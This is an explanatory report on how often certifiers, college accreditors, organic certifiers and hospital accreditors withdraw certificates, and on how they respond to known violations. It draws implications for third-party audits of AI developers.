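# How Often Certifiers Withdraw Certificates, and What That Means for Audits of AI Models

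## What does withdrawing a certificate mean, and who can do it?

In certification, one organisation, the certifier, checks another, the client, against a written standard and issues a certificate if the client passes. Factories hold certificates for quality control, software firms for information security, and colleges for teaching quality. The certifier is usually a private body, and the client usually pays it. Withdrawal is the certifier's decision to end a certificate before its expiry date because the client has failed a requirement. Some laws and voluntary schemes now apply parts of certification to the companies that train the most capable AI models, but the working rules come from older industries.

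In most industries, "accreditation" means an overseer's approval of a certifier. In US education and health care, it means certification itself, in which an accreditor inspects a college or hospital and vouches for it directly.

### Who writes, who checks and who pays

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes many of the standards that firms seek certificates for, but it does not certify anyone. The public sometimes assumes that an ISO 9001 certificate, which covers quality management, is ISO's own judgment of the firm. ISO's *How to become a certification body* places responsibility for the certificate on the certifier that issued it. ISO and its national members get their income from membership fees and sales of the standards, which do not depend on whether any one client passes.

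Certifiers depend on their clients for income. A client chooses its certifier, signs a contract with it and pays for the audits. Large certifiers such as DNV, a Norwegian company, and BSI, the British Standards Institution, follow ISO/IEC 17021-1 when they certify management systems, which are the procedures by which a firm runs its quality control, environmental protection or information security. The current edition is ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2015), and Standards Malaysia's *Conformity assessment* (2017) is an identical national version. The standard classes the client's fee as "a potential threat to impartiality". It also lists intimidation as a threat, for example when a client threatens to replace the auditor.

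An overseer, usually one national body per country, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), assesses whether certifiers follow the rulebook, and the certifiers pay it for the assessments. National overseers recognise one another's work through an international body, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which began operating on 1 January 2026. It unites the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) with its counterpart for laboratories, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, a page from the American overseer ANAB. IAF's *Why Use Accredited Management Systems CB* (2021) notes that accreditation, the overseer's approval, is voluntary in many countries and that a certifier without it may still be reputable. However, an overseer cannot discipline a certifier that never sought its approval.

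Relying parties are the buyers, insurers and regulators who act on a certificate but don't pay the certifier. They can look up a certificate in IAF CertSearch, a global database, though according to ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* it lists only certificates from accredited certifiers. They can also ask the certifier, which must disclose a certificate's status on request unless there are exceptional reasons not to, such as a client's security needs. A buyer who thinks a certified supplier is breaking the standard has to complain to the supplier's certifier. ISO offers to help the two sides talk but cannot guarantee a resolution.

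Only the certifier that issued a certificate can withdraw it, and the certifier is the only party in the certification chain that the client pays. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the certifier must keep authority over that decision and may not outsource it. An overseer such as UKAS can act against the certifier but does not take over its decisions about individual clients. UKAS's *Sanctions* records that UKAS suspended one certification body between July and September 2026.

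American colleges have a similar chain with fewer links. Accreditors are membership bodies to which colleges pay dues, and each writes its own standards on subjects listed in federal law. The US Department of Education oversees accreditors and, under the U.S. Code, may recognise one for at most five years at a time. It can limit, suspend or end that recognition if the accreditor fails to apply the legal criteria effectively. The federal government is also the largest relying party, because it pays out student aid based on accreditation.

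### One certificate from first audit to withdrawal

When a manufacturer applies for an ISO 9001 certificate, its first audit has two stages under ISO/IEC 17021-1. In stage 1, the auditors check whether the firm is ready, for instance whether it runs internal audits. In stage 2, they visit the site and gather evidence on every requirement of the standard by interviewing staff, watching processes and reading records. They work from samples, and the rules state that no audit guarantees full conformity. The auditors then recommend whether to grant the certificate, and different people at the certifier decide.

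A failure to meet a requirement is a nonconformity. It is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. Several minor nonconformities under the same requirement can together amount to a major one. Before granting a certificate, the certifier must verify that the client has corrected every major nonconformity. If the certifier cannot verify this within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, the client needs only an acceptable plan to correct it.

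The certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors return for a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year, with the first no more than 12 months after the decision to certify. In the third year, they carry out a fuller audit for renewal. A surveillance audit need not cover the whole system. The certifier may also visit at short notice or unannounced, for example to look into a complaint.

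Suppose the second surveillance audit finds the manufacturer shipping parts without the checks its own procedures require, and the auditors grade this as a major nonconformity. They record the evidence and discuss it with the firm, but they may not suggest a cause or a remedy. The firm has to analyse the cause and describe its correction "within a defined time". ISO/IEC 17021-1 doesn't specify a number of days, and the auditors and the firm agree on a time frame for the response at the closing meeting. Because a major nonconformity can put the certificate at risk, the lead auditor must also report it to the certifier, where competent staff who took no part in the audit review whether the firm can keep its certificate.

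The certifier must suspend the certificate if the firm's failure is persistent or serious, or if the firm refuses to allow audits at the required frequency. The certificate is invalid during the suspension. If the firm resolves the problem, the certifier must restore the certificate. If the firm misses the certifier's deadline, the certifier must withdraw the certificate or narrow its scope. According to a note in the rules, most suspensions would not exceed six months. The rules require these steps, but the certifier decides what counts as serious, sets the deadline and judges whether the firm has resolved the problem.

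The certifiers' own procedures give them a little more discretion than the international text, under which a certifier "shall suspend" a certificate if the certified system has "persistently or seriously" failed. DNV's *Procedure for suspension and withdrawal of certificate* uses "may initiate suspension" and "persistently and seriously". Read literally, the "and" sets a higher bar, although the wording alone does not show how DNV's staff apply it. BSI's *Understanding the status of your certification* also uses "may" but keeps the "or".

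DNV can suspend a client for failing to respond adequately to a nonconformity, leaving a major part of the system unimplemented, or having a documented system that no longer matches the organisation after a merger or other change. It can also suspend a client based on evidence from authorities, for instance after a serious accident that suggests the system is ineffective. Some grounds have little to do with quality, such as unpaid fees or misuse of the certification mark. Instead of suspending, DNV can warn the client that it is considering suspension or remove the failing part of the business from the certificate. In serious cases, it can withdraw the certificate without suspending it first.

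Time limits vary even within one company. In the procedure on DNV's African site, clients normally have 21 days to appeal, and for many schemes a suspension should not normally exceed six months. The version that DNV publishes for Taiwan normally allows 10 working days for an appeal and limits every suspension to six months. It also requires both DNV and the client to tell anyone who asks that the certificate is under suspension. BSI refers only to "a defined timeline".

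The certifier handles appeals against its own decisions and remains responsible for the outcome at every level. The people who handle an appeal must have had no part in the audit or the decision. A client that loses its certificate must stop using the mark and take down advertising that refers to it.

### Other ways for a certificate to end or shrink

Certifiers have several milder outcomes open to them, and clients have one of their own.

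| Event | Who brings it about | What happens to the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | The certifier, sometimes at the client's request | Invalid for a time, followed by restoration, reduced scope or withdrawal |
| Reduced scope | The certifier | Still valid, but for fewer sites, products or activities |
| Withdrawal | The certifier | Ends early because of a failure |
| Expiry | Nobody has to act | Ends on its printed date unless the certifier renews it |
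| Voluntary exit | The client | Ends because the client gives it up or lets it lapse |

A client can also lose its certificate because of a failure without anyone withdrawing it. If a major nonconformity is still open at the end of the three-year term, the certifier cannot renew the certificate, which then expires. The client can get it back without a new stage 2 audit if it completes the outstanding steps within six months.

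BSI can also withdraw a certificate because the client asks it to or has stopped offering the certified service. A published count of "withdrawn" certificates may therefore mix penalties with business closures and changes of plan. In the chapters that follow, "withdrawal" means only a certifier's decision to end a certificate because of a failure.

A client that expects to lose its certificate also has a reason to leave first. US law discourages colleges from doing this. Under the U.S. Code, a college is barred from federal aid programmes for 24 months if it gives up its accreditation while under a suspension order or a "show cause" order, which requires it to argue why it should keep its status. The same bar applies when an accreditor withdraws accreditation for cause. Accreditors must also report voluntary departures to the Department of Education within 10 business days, according to the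 eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. A firm with an ISO 9001 certificate faces no rule this strict when it moves to a new certifier, though the new certifier must get enough information to make its own decision.

Certificates also differ from audit reports, though the same audit can produce both. An audit report is a dated statement of what the auditors examined and found. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certifier to give the client a written report after every audit, including the findings, any unresolved issues and a disclaimer about sampling. The certifier owns the report but generally may not show it to others without the client's consent, so relying parties tend to see only the certificate. A report grants no continuing status, so there is nothing to suspend, although an auditor can correct it or write a harsher one the following year. The same difference applies to AI, where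 an outside audit may produce a report but no certificate.

A government licence, unlike a certificate, is permission to operate. A factory that loses its ISO 9001 certificate may lawfully keep making parts, but a business that loses a licence it needs has to stop. In the US, states license or otherwise authorise colleges to operate, and accreditors judge their quality. A college needs approval from both its state and an accreditor to take part in federal aid programmes.

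### What the client loses

The effect of a withdrawal depends on what other people use the certificate for. For ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 (environmental management) certificates, those uses are mostly commercial. IAF notes that companies and public bodies use them to select suppliers and to decide who may tender for contracts. A manufacturer could therefore lose much of its business if its main customers insist on ISO 9001, but little more than a logo on its website if its customers never ask for it.

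US law requires a college to have a recognised accreditor to take part in federal aid programmes. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's College Accreditation Overhaul Moves a Step Forward* (2026) puts the aid that depends on these accreditors at more than $100 billion a year. A college that loses its accreditation for cause is barred from the programmes for 24 months, even if it finds another accreditor, unless the original accreditor rescinds its decision. The main exception is for religious colleges. If an accreditor acted for reasons related to a college's religious mission and unrelated to the legal criteria, the Department must let the college keep its eligibility while it looks for another accreditor.

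Because the decision has such large consequences, the law requires procedures that a factory's certifier does not have to offer. The accreditor must give the college a written account of its deficiencies and a chance to respond. The college can appeal, with a lawyer, to a panel that excludes current members of the body that ruled against it, and the withdrawal is not final until the panel has heard the case. If the only ground is financial, the college may ask the accreditor once to consider significant new financial information. Any dispute after that must go to arbitration before a federal court can hear it. The accreditor must also require a "teach-out plan" for enrolled students to finish their courses.

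The timetable is also longer. *Withdrawal of Accreditation* (2018), the procedure of the New England Commission of Higher Education (NECHE), gives a college two years to come back into compliance, which the commission may extend for good cause. The commission can move faster against a college that is not on probation if the failure is fundamental to the college's integrity or to its ability to comply within the two years. If the commission has reason to believe such a college may fall short of its standards, it first gives the college a chance to show cause why it should keep its accreditation.

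On 29 October 2026 the Department of Education issued a final rule revising the standards by which it recognises accreditors. Spitalniak (2026) reports in *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul* that the rule has no substantive changes from the August draft. According to CHEA (2026), an association of colleges that follows accreditation policy, rules published before 1 November generally take effect on 1 July 2027. The link between accreditation and student aid is set by statute, so a departmental rule cannot repeal it.

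## How often do certifiers withdraw certificates?

Certifiers do not often withdraw certificates. In the sectors with usable counts, they end or suspend between one certificate in 560 and one in 50 each year, and the higher rate consists almost entirely of suspensions.

### American colleges

The most careful count comes from *Higher Education* (2014), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO collected the sanctions that accreditors imposed on schools between October 2009 and March 2014: warnings, "show cause" orders, probations and terminations (the accreditors' word for withdrawals). The schools in the study ranged from small vocational schools to large research universities.

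Over four and a half years, accreditors sanctioned 621 of 8,187 accredited schools (7.6%). They terminated the accreditation of 66, which is 10.6% of the sanctioned schools and 0.8% of all schools. That is an average of about 0.18% of all schools a year, or one in 560. Most of the 66 had some warning, since 45 had received at least one other sanction earlier in the period, usually probation.

The terminated schools were unrepresentative of American higher education. Of the 66, 55 were for-profit and one was public, although for-profit schools made up only about 38% of the schools in federal aid programmes. Most had fewer than 1,000 students and offered no programme longer than two years.

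Accreditors most often cited a school's finances when they terminated its accreditation. GAO read the letters that accreditors sent to schools in fiscal year 2012 and found that they cited finances in 62% of terminations and academic quality in 31% (a letter could give several reasons). Third Way's *Accreditation Q&A Explainer* describes a more recent case, in which NECHE, the New England accreditor, put Bay State College on probation in 2022 and withdrew its accreditation the next year, citing falling enrolment and a budget deficit.

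GAO also compared how accreditors treated schools with weak and strong student outcomes, using several measures that included graduation, dropout and loan default rates. On average, accreditors were no more likely to terminate schools with weak outcomes or put them on probation than schools with strong ones. They were much more likely to sanction schools in poor financial health. A school with the lowest of the department's financial health scores had an estimated 29% chance of termination or probation, against 1.4% for a school with the highest.

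Accreditors told GAO that finances are easier to judge because accepted measures exist, and that federal graduation rates leave out part-time and returning students. The complaint is fair but doesn't explain the whole result. Regional accreditors, whose members are mostly public and nonprofit colleges, did sanction schools with weak outcomes more often than schools with stronger ones. National accreditors, whose members are mostly for-profit, did not, even though they are the ones that often set numerical targets for student outcomes. At least for national accreditors, the termination rate seems to track financial trouble much more closely than poor teaching.

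Sanction rates also varied widely among accreditors. Half of the 38 that GAO examined issued no formal sanctions, although these were mostly small and together covered under 6% of schools. Two others sanctioned fewer than 2% of their members, and one sanctioned 41%.

In *What Happens When Accreditors Sanction Colleges*, Flores (2018) found a similar spread among ten large accreditors between 2010 and 2015. National accreditors withdrew accreditation from 34 of the 188 colleges (18%) that they had placed under a serious sanction, such as probation, and whose outcome was known. Regional accreditors withdrew it from 7 of 99 (7%). Among the national accreditors, ACCET withdrew it from 11 of 30 and ACICS from 4 of 72. Of all the colleges they accredited, national accreditors withdrew accreditation from 1.7% over the period and regional ones from 0.2%. Flores suggests that the gap may come from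 differences between the colleges, since many nationally accredited schools are small businesses that depend on enrolment and student aid.

Newer figures are harder to use. CHEA's *Review Procedures* lists 114 withdrawals for 2023, down from 252 to 344 a year between 2018 and 2021. Most of the 114 concerned specialised schools or single programmes, such as a nursing course. Regional accreditors withdrew accreditation 4 times and reaffirmed it 561 times. CHEA doesn't give the number of accredited schools, which is needed to calculate a withdrawal rate, and accreditors define the actions differently. The total number of reported actions also nearly doubled between 2021 and 2023 while withdrawals halved, so the fall may reflect which accreditors reported more than how they behaved. The Department of Education's database, created in 2016, would be a better source for updating GAO's rate. According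 to GAO, it logs changes of status daily.

### Trade schools in the 1980s

Accreditors of for-profit schools once terminated accreditation more often. GAO's *School Accreditation* (1990) used records that a Senate subcommittee had subpoenaed from seven accreditors of trade schools, covering beauty schools, technical schools, home-study courses and others. The seven terminated the accreditation of 315 schools in fiscal years 1985 to 1989. As of May 1990, they had 5,585 accredited schools and branches, so the rate was 5.6% over five years, or about 1.1% a year. That is six times the later rate for all colleges.

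The true rate was probably even higher. The seven accreditors approved 1,880 first-time applicants during those five years, so there were likely fewer schools on average than in 1990. The 5,585 figure also includes branch campuses.

It is fairer to compare these trade schools with only the for-profit schools in the 2014 study. GAO's membership figures imply that there were roughly 3,650 such schools, and accreditors terminated the accreditation of 55, or about 0.33% a year. The termination rate among for-profit schools therefore fell by about two thirds between the late 1980s and the early 2010s.

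The cause of the fall is unclear. Loan defaults at trade schools were high in the 1980s, and GAO's *Higher Education* (1996) found that the number of accredited for-profit schools had fallen since 1992 because more schools closed and accreditors tightened their oversight. The worst schools may have been gone by 2009. But the same drop would have occurred if accreditors had become more forgiving, or if schools had learned to leave before a decision.

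### Organic farms and food businesses

The best regular figures outside education come from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which runs an organic label. USDA approves and oversees about 75 private and state-run certifiers, which inspect farms and food businesses around the world. USDA (2022) reported that 626 operations lost certification through suspension or revocation in 2021, or 1.4% of the 45,830 certified at the start of 2022. For 2022, USDA reported nearly 1,000 losses against 46,372 certified operations, or about 2.1%. The rates for American operations were lower than these overall rates in both years (1.0% and 1.6%).

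Nearly all of these losses are suspensions. Kloosterman (2020), in *Almost 600 organic certifications suspended in FY 2019*, reports figures for two earlier years, with 595 suspensions and 14 revocations in fiscal 2019 and 548 suspensions and 16 revocations in fiscal 2018. If the number of certified operations in 2019 was close to the later figure of 45,830, certifiers and USDA revoked about 0.03% of certificates that year. The organic rate is therefore lower than the college rate under the strict definition of withdrawal.

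The strict definition somewhat understates enforcement in the organic system, though. USDA treats a suspended operation as having lost its certification, and a business that sells organic goods while suspended commits a further violation. In 2023, USDA pursued two Chilean berry companies over several violations, including such sales. A farm can therefore lose its organic income for as long as a suspension lasts. The totals do not show how many suspended farms regained certification.

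The jump between 2021 and 2022 also calls for some caution. Losses rose by more than half while the number of certified operations grew by about 1%, and organic farmers are unlikely to have become so much less honest in one year. Enforcement had been speeding up as USDA hired and trained more investigators and cut the average complaint investigation from just over 13 months in 2018 to less than 4 in 2022. USDA was already crediting its stepped-up enforcement in 2020, when 679 operations lost certification, according to Food Safety News' *Enforcement stepped up in past year to protect USDA's organic label* (2021).

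The series ends in 2022 because the newest annual report on USDA's list, which covers 2023, gives no total for suspensions and revocations. It also gives 43,583 certified operations at the start of 2023, about 2,800 fewer than the previous report gave for the same date. With the lower number, the loss rate for 2022 would be 2.3%.

### Schemes without a published rate

ISO 9001 is by far the largest scheme discussed here, but nobody seems to publish how many of its certificates are withdrawn, or why. The annual ISO Survey doesn't show this because it counts valid certificates, which accredited certifiers report voluntarily (ISO, 2021). In the survey for 2020, they reported 916,842 ISO 9001 certificates, covering about 1.3 million sites.

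The total had grown by 4%, or roughly 35,000 certificates. This net gain doesn't show how many certificates ended, since it could come from 40,000 new certificates and 5,000 endings, or from 200,000 new certificates and 165,000 endings. Even a count of endings would include firms that closed or lost interest, as well as certificates that certifiers withdrew. Country figures are even less reliable, because they change when a large certifier doesn't submit its data, as happened in 2020 for Belgium, Korea, Mexico and others. ISO warns that the survey "is not a database" and asks readers to keep this in mind when they interpret trends.

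Aerospace suppliers have a shared register, the OASIS database, where buyers can look up the status of a supplier's quality certificate. The Forest Stewardship Council and the Marine Stewardship Council, which run the best-known labels for timber and wild-caught fish, also keep public registers. These registers are useful for checking a particular supplier, but none of the three seems to have a regularly published withdrawal rate. A count of inactive entries would not be a good substitute, because not every inactive entry reflects a penalty.

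### What the counts miss

Voluntary exits are probably the largest gap in the official count. Of the seven accreditors in GAO's 1990 report, the two biggest covered beauty schools and technical schools. Together they terminated the accreditation of 168 schools in five years, while more than 200 of their schools let accreditation expire without reapplying. Another 27 technical schools withdrew their applications and had accreditation from a different agency. Some of these schools may have left for innocent reasons. If half of those that let accreditation lapse did so to avoid termination, these accreditors pushed schools out at a rate about 60% higher than the official one.

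Organic certification shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. In January 2023, USDA ordered certifiers to examine livestock dealers and processors more closely. By spring 2025, according to USDA (2025), certifiers had issued 134 notices of noncompliance and proposed 15 suspensions and one revocation. One operation had been suspended, one had lost its certificate through revocation, and two had surrendered theirs, so counting surrenders doubles the number of departures from two to four. Nine businesses also left the organic market in an investigation of Mexican blackberries, but USDA doesn't separate those that surrendered their certificates from those that certifiers suspended.

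Exits can also be recorded under a milder name. The Congressional Research Service's *Organic Agriculture Standards* (2025) reports that 60% of the complaint cases USDA closed in 2023 ended in "voluntary compliance". Most complaints concern businesses that were never certified, but "voluntary compliance" also covers a certified business that leaves the organic market.

Settlements keep other cases out of the count. When an operation appeals a proposed suspension or revocation, USDA often negotiates terms that let it stay certified. In 2023, USDA closed 83 appeals, settling 49 and upholding the proposed penalty in 14. USDA's *Organic Insider* (2026) describes a Mexican raspberry grower who contaminated a crop by using the same spraying equipment on non-organic onions. The grower surrendered certification for the affected fields and accepted an extra inspection each year but kept the rest of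 the certificate, so a count of operations that lost certification would not include this case.

Other problems push the count up. Certifiers such as DNV can suspend a client over unpaid fees, and USDA doesn't break down its totals by cause, so they may count a farmer who retired and stopped paying alongside one who committed fraud. Adding suspensions to withdrawals also raises the figure, since many sanctions end without a withdrawal. Most of the 72 ACICS colleges in Flores's sample had returned to good standing within six months. Only 10% were still under serious sanction at that point, and only 6% ever lost accreditation. Sanctions lasted far longer for Southern colleges under the regional accreditor SACS, with 86% still on sanction at six months.

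The registers are also incomplete. Accreditors must report terminations and probations to the Department of Education, but not warnings or show cause orders. When GAO wrote to accreditors that had reported none, it found 116 more. The number of sanctioned schools is therefore a minimum, and the share of them that lost accreditation, 10.6%, is if anything too high. The number of terminations is uncertain too. GAO's yearly chart shows 11 for fiscal 2012, but its review of accreditors' letters for the same year covered 26. Using 26 would raise the total to 81 and the annual rate from 0.18% to 0.22%.

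### Why a 1% rate is hard to read

Suppose these problems were solved and a certifier with 1,000 clients withdrew ten certificates in a year, all for serious violations. Its withdrawal rate would be 1%. Whether that is good news depends on how many clients had a serious violation and how many of those violations the certifier found, neither of which the rate measures.

| Certifier with 1,000 clients | Clients with a serious violation | Violations found | Certificates withdrawn | Withdrawal rate, all clients | Withdrawal rate, violations found |
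|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, with honest clients | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1% | 100% |
| Lenient | 200 | 200 | 10 | 1% | 5% |
| Strict but unobservant | 200 | 10 | 10 | 1% | 100% |

The raw withdrawal rate is the share of clients with a serious violation, times the share of those violations that the certifier finds, times the share of found violations that lead to withdrawal. This is 1% × 100% × 100% in the first row, 20% × 100% × 5% in the second, and 20% × 5% × 100% in the third. All three equal 1%, so a relying party who sees only that rate cannot tell the certifiers apart, although the second and third each leave 190 serious violators with valid certificates.

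A certifier's own files would reveal the problem with the second certifier but not the third, whose record looks perfect because it never noticed the other 190 violations. Detecting the third certifier's failure requires outside evidence, such as findings from government inspectors who visit the same hospitals as a private accreditor. GAO's comparison with student outcomes is outside evidence too, though imperfect, and we can learn more about the accreditors from it than from the 0.8% figure.

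For AI audits, the small number of possible clients makes a raw rate even less useful. A scheme that certified ten frontier developers would withdraw about one certificate every 55 years at the college rate of 0.18% a year, and about one every five years at the organic rate of 2.1%. The chance of five years without a withdrawal would be 91% at the college rate and about one in three at the organic rate, so an outsider could learn very little from a clean record. There is also little reason to expect either rate to apply to AI developers. The colleges that lost accreditation were mostly small and short of money, unlike the largest AI developers.

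### The rates side by side

The annual figures below are simple averages over each period. Those from Flores are approximate, because the sample includes only sanctions with known outcomes.

| Sector and period | Certified clients | Lost certification | Share over the period | Share per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US colleges, Oct 2009 to Mar 2014 (GAO) | 8,187 | 66 terminated | 0.8% | 0.18% |
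| For-profit schools among them | About 3,650 (estimate) | 55 terminated | 1.5% | 0.33% |
| National college accreditors, 2010–2015 (Flores) | 2,052 | At least 34 withdrawn | 1.7% | About 0.3% |
| Regional college accreditors, 2010–2015 (Flores) | 3,391 | At least 7 withdrawn | 0.2% | About 0.04% |
| US trade schools, fiscal 1985–1989 (GAO) | 5,585, including branches, in May 1990 | 315 terminated | 5.6% | 1.1% |
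| USDA organic, 2021 | 45,830 | 626 suspended or revoked | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| USDA organic, 2022 | 46,372 | Nearly 1,000 suspended or revoked | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| USDA organic, fiscal 2019, revocations only | About 45,000 (assumed) | 14 revoked | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| ISO 9001, 2020 | 916,842 certificates | No published count | Unknown | Unknown |
| Aerospace, forest and fishery certificates | Listed in registers | No regular published count | Unknown | Unknown |

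## Do certifiers act when a serious violation is already known?

Certifiers often do not act on serious violations that are already known. The best evidence comes from American hospitals, where the largest certifier rarely withdraws accreditation even after government inspectors have found serious violations. In 2017 the Wall Street Journal examined about 350 accredited hospitals that violated Medicare's rules in 2014 and found that about 1% had lost their accreditation.

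This 1% is a conditional withdrawal rate, the share of clients with a known serious violation that lose their certificate. It is similar to the annual rates in other industries but more informative, because it covers only clients whose violations are already established. A low figure therefore reflects how the certifier responded, and cannot be explained by honest clients or undetected violations.

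It helps if an inspector other than the certifier found the violation. Flores's figures for colleges under serious sanction are also conditional rates, but they cover only colleges that accreditors chose to sanction, so they leave out any college whose accreditor excused its violations.

Even a good certifier's conditional rate would be well below 100%, because many clients correct a serious violation quickly and most schemes give them time to do so. A low rate is more worrying if the same clients commit further violations, or if another authority has already given up on them.

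### Hospitals that violated Medicare's rules

To receive payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, a hospital must meet federal health and safety conditions. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, can have a state agency inspect the hospital, or the hospital can pay a private accreditor that CMS has approved. CMS treats accredited hospitals as meeting the conditions, which is called "deemed status". According to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025), 82% of hospitals in Medicare had deemed status in fiscal 2021. Most of these use the Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredited nearly 80% of US hospitals at the time of the Journal's analysis. State inspectors still visit accredited hospitals to investigate complaints, so the state and the accreditor may each have findings on the same hospital.

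The Journal published Stephanie Armour's analysis on 8 September 2017. Its reporters compiled a database of violations and accreditation decisions, according to Becker's ASC Review's *The Joint Commission rarely revokes accreditation*, and drew on hundreds of inspection reports from 2014 to 2016. Summaries of the article disagree about who wrote those reports. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission rarely revokes accreditation from hospitals that put patients at risk* and Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient safety issues rarely spur Joint Commission to withdraw seal of approval* attribute them to the Joint Commission. Healthcare Dive and KFF Health News' *Despite Serious Safety Issues, Hospital Watchdog Didn't Change Its Rating Of Facility* (2017) say that state or federal inspectors found the violations. The second account is more likely, since accreditors' inspection reports are secret and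 the article opens with details from a federal one. The sample therefore consists of hospitals with violations on the government's files, which is what a conditional rate requires. It does not represent hospitals in general.

More than a third of the 350 hospitals had further violations in the next two years. Citizen Newspaper Group's *Thinking About Health* adds that 60% had violations in the previous three years as well. More than 30 hospitals kept their accreditation even though CMS had found "immediate jeopardy" violations, the most serious class, which had caused or were likely to cause serious injury or death.

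The summaries give no separate withdrawal rate for the gravest class of violations, but a rough ceiling is 12%. One per cent of 350 hospitals is three or four. If four hospitals lost accreditation, all of them in the gravest class, and at least 30 others in that class kept it, the rate was at most 4 in 34. The true rate is probably lower, because some of the four may have had lesser violations. Becker's ASC Review reports 250 hospitals and "less than one percent", which would lower the ceiling further.

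One of the hospitals was Cooley Dickinson in Northampton, Massachusetts. A pregnant woman died after the hospital failed to ensure treatment for her high blood pressure, and a couple of months later two babies died within six weeks of each other. CMS threatened to cut off the hospital's Medicare funding. Most patients never knew, and the Joint Commission let the hospital keep claiming full accreditation.

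Mark Chassin, then the Commission's chief executive, told the Journal that the Commission doesn't routinely revoke accreditation because it concentrates on preventing harm. He described its mission as helping hospitals improve their care. That aim is reasonable, and a hospital that has fixed a fault need not lose its accreditation. But the further violations suggest that help was not enough for many of these hospitals. Chassin's reply also doesn't explain why they kept full accreditation while the problems lasted. The Commission has a status milder than revocation, "preliminary denial of accreditation", but KFF Health News reported that it typically didn't revoke or even modify accreditation when state inspectors found serious violations.

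CMS rarely terminates facilities from Medicare either. Its *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026), a new federal rule, reports that the agency terminated 58 accredited facilities, including hospitals, hospices, surgery centres and others, for unresolved health and safety problems between January 2015 and September 2023. That is fewer than seven a year, or about 0.04% of the roughly 15,000 accredited facilities. By this measure, the Joint Commission may be no more lenient than the government.

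CMS and accreditors differ more in what they do before termination. When state inspectors find a serious deficiency in an accredited hospital, CMS removes its deemed status and places it under state supervision until it complies, but the accreditor may do nothing. CMS found several facilities that remained nominally accredited after losing deemed status. Some kept their accreditation even after termination, including two of the three hospitals whose safety problems the Journal described. These cases are the hardest to reconcile with Chassin's reply, because the government had already concluded that the hospitals were not correcting their problems.

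Other investigations had similar findings. KFF Health News' *Despite Safety Violations Linked To Deaths, Psychiatric Hospitals Remain Fully Accredited* describes a 2018 Journal report that more than 100 psychiatric hospitals had stayed fully accredited despite serious violations, some linked to deaths or sexual assaults. KFF Health News' *Chicago Tribune Investigation Says JCAHO Favors Hospitals More Than Public Safety* summarises an older Tribune investigation, which found that fewer than 1% of the hospitals the Commission had surveyed in 17 years failed to get accreditation. One Florida hospital received a high rating after federal officials had found its patients in immediate jeopardy from poor infection control. Los Angeles Times' *Hospitals’ Watchdog Raises Violation Threshold* reported that in 2006 the Commission raised the number of deficiencies a hospital could accumulate before facing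 a sanction.

### Violations that accreditors do not find

The violations at all these hospitals were already on file with the government, so the accreditor's failure was that it didn't act. An accreditor can also miss a violation, and then it never has to decide whether to withdraw accreditation. Better inspections could help only with violations that nobody has found, and a stricter duty to withdraw only with those the accreditor already knows about and tolerates.

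The federal government used to measure directly how often accreditors missed serious deficiencies. Within 60 days of an accreditor's survey (the American term for an inspection), state inspectors did their own full survey of the same facility without knowing what the accreditor had found. CMS then checked the state's findings for "condition-level" deficiencies, those serious enough to limit a facility's ability to give adequate care or to endanger patients. If the accreditor had recorded nothing comparable, even as a minor deficiency, CMS counted it as a miss.

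The latest figures, published in September 2025, include no full year after fiscal 2019. CMS suspended the checks in March 2020 because of the pandemic and did none in fiscal 2021.

| Facility type, fiscal 2019 | State checks | Facilities with a serious deficiency | Accreditor missed at least one | Misses as a share of all checks | Misses as a share of deficient facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
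| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 12 | 9 | 45% | 75% |
| Critical access hospitals (small, mostly rural) | 13 | 7 | 6 | 46% | 86% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |
| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 100% |
| Outpatient surgery centres | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 88% |
| All six | 315 | 107 | 93 | 30% | 87% |

CMS publishes a "disparity rate", the share of all checks in which the accreditor missed a serious deficiency that state inspectors found. Like a raw withdrawal rate, it is low wherever few facilities have serious deficiencies. The rate for home health agencies was 8%, but state inspectors found serious deficiencies at only eight agencies, and accreditors had missed something serious at seven of them. The last column, calculated from CMS's counts, avoids this problem by including only facilities where state inspectors found a serious deficiency.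 For hospitals, accreditors had missed something serious at 88% of these facilities in 2019 and 95% (18 of 19) in the five months of checks in fiscal 2020.

These percentages overstate how much accreditors miss. CMS gives no partial credit, so it records a miss even when an accreditor found four of a hospital's five serious deficiencies. In fiscal 2020 the Joint Commission had a miss at all five psychiatric hospitals in the sample, although at each one it had recorded some of the same problems as the state. Conditions can also change in 60 days. Many misses concern the building, including its fire safety, rather than patient care. For the Joint Commission's general hospitals in fiscal 2020, the disparity rate was 35% for the physical environment and 8% for everything else, though a year earlier the rates were 23% and 31%. CMS warns that a high rate doesn't necessarily mean the accreditor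 did poor work. Even so, accreditors missed at least one serious deficiency at nearly nine in ten of the facilities that had any, which is too many for chance or timing alone to explain.

CMS has also observed accreditors at work and identified some likely reasons. Some surveyors kept to a fixed timetable whatever they found, or used yes/no checklists where state inspectors would investigate further. Some may have accepted a facility's word that it complied, without checking documents or observing staff. In nine of 22 applications for CMS approval between 2017 and 2021, the accreditor had not reviewed enough records.

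An accreditor may also find a problem but grade it too low. It must refuse accreditation to a facility with a condition-level deficiency at its first survey, but it can pass one with a minor deficiency and a plan of correction. CMS found that accreditors had sometimes graded serious deficiencies as minor, and it warns that this may make the number of denials look too low. In fiscal 2021, accreditors reported 295 denials among about 15,000 facilities, compared with 904 voluntary exits. The Joint Commission denied accreditation 4 times in 913 hospital surveys, while DNV, a certifier that also accredits hospitals, denied it 13 times in 167. DNV did proportionally more first surveys, which may explain part of the difference.

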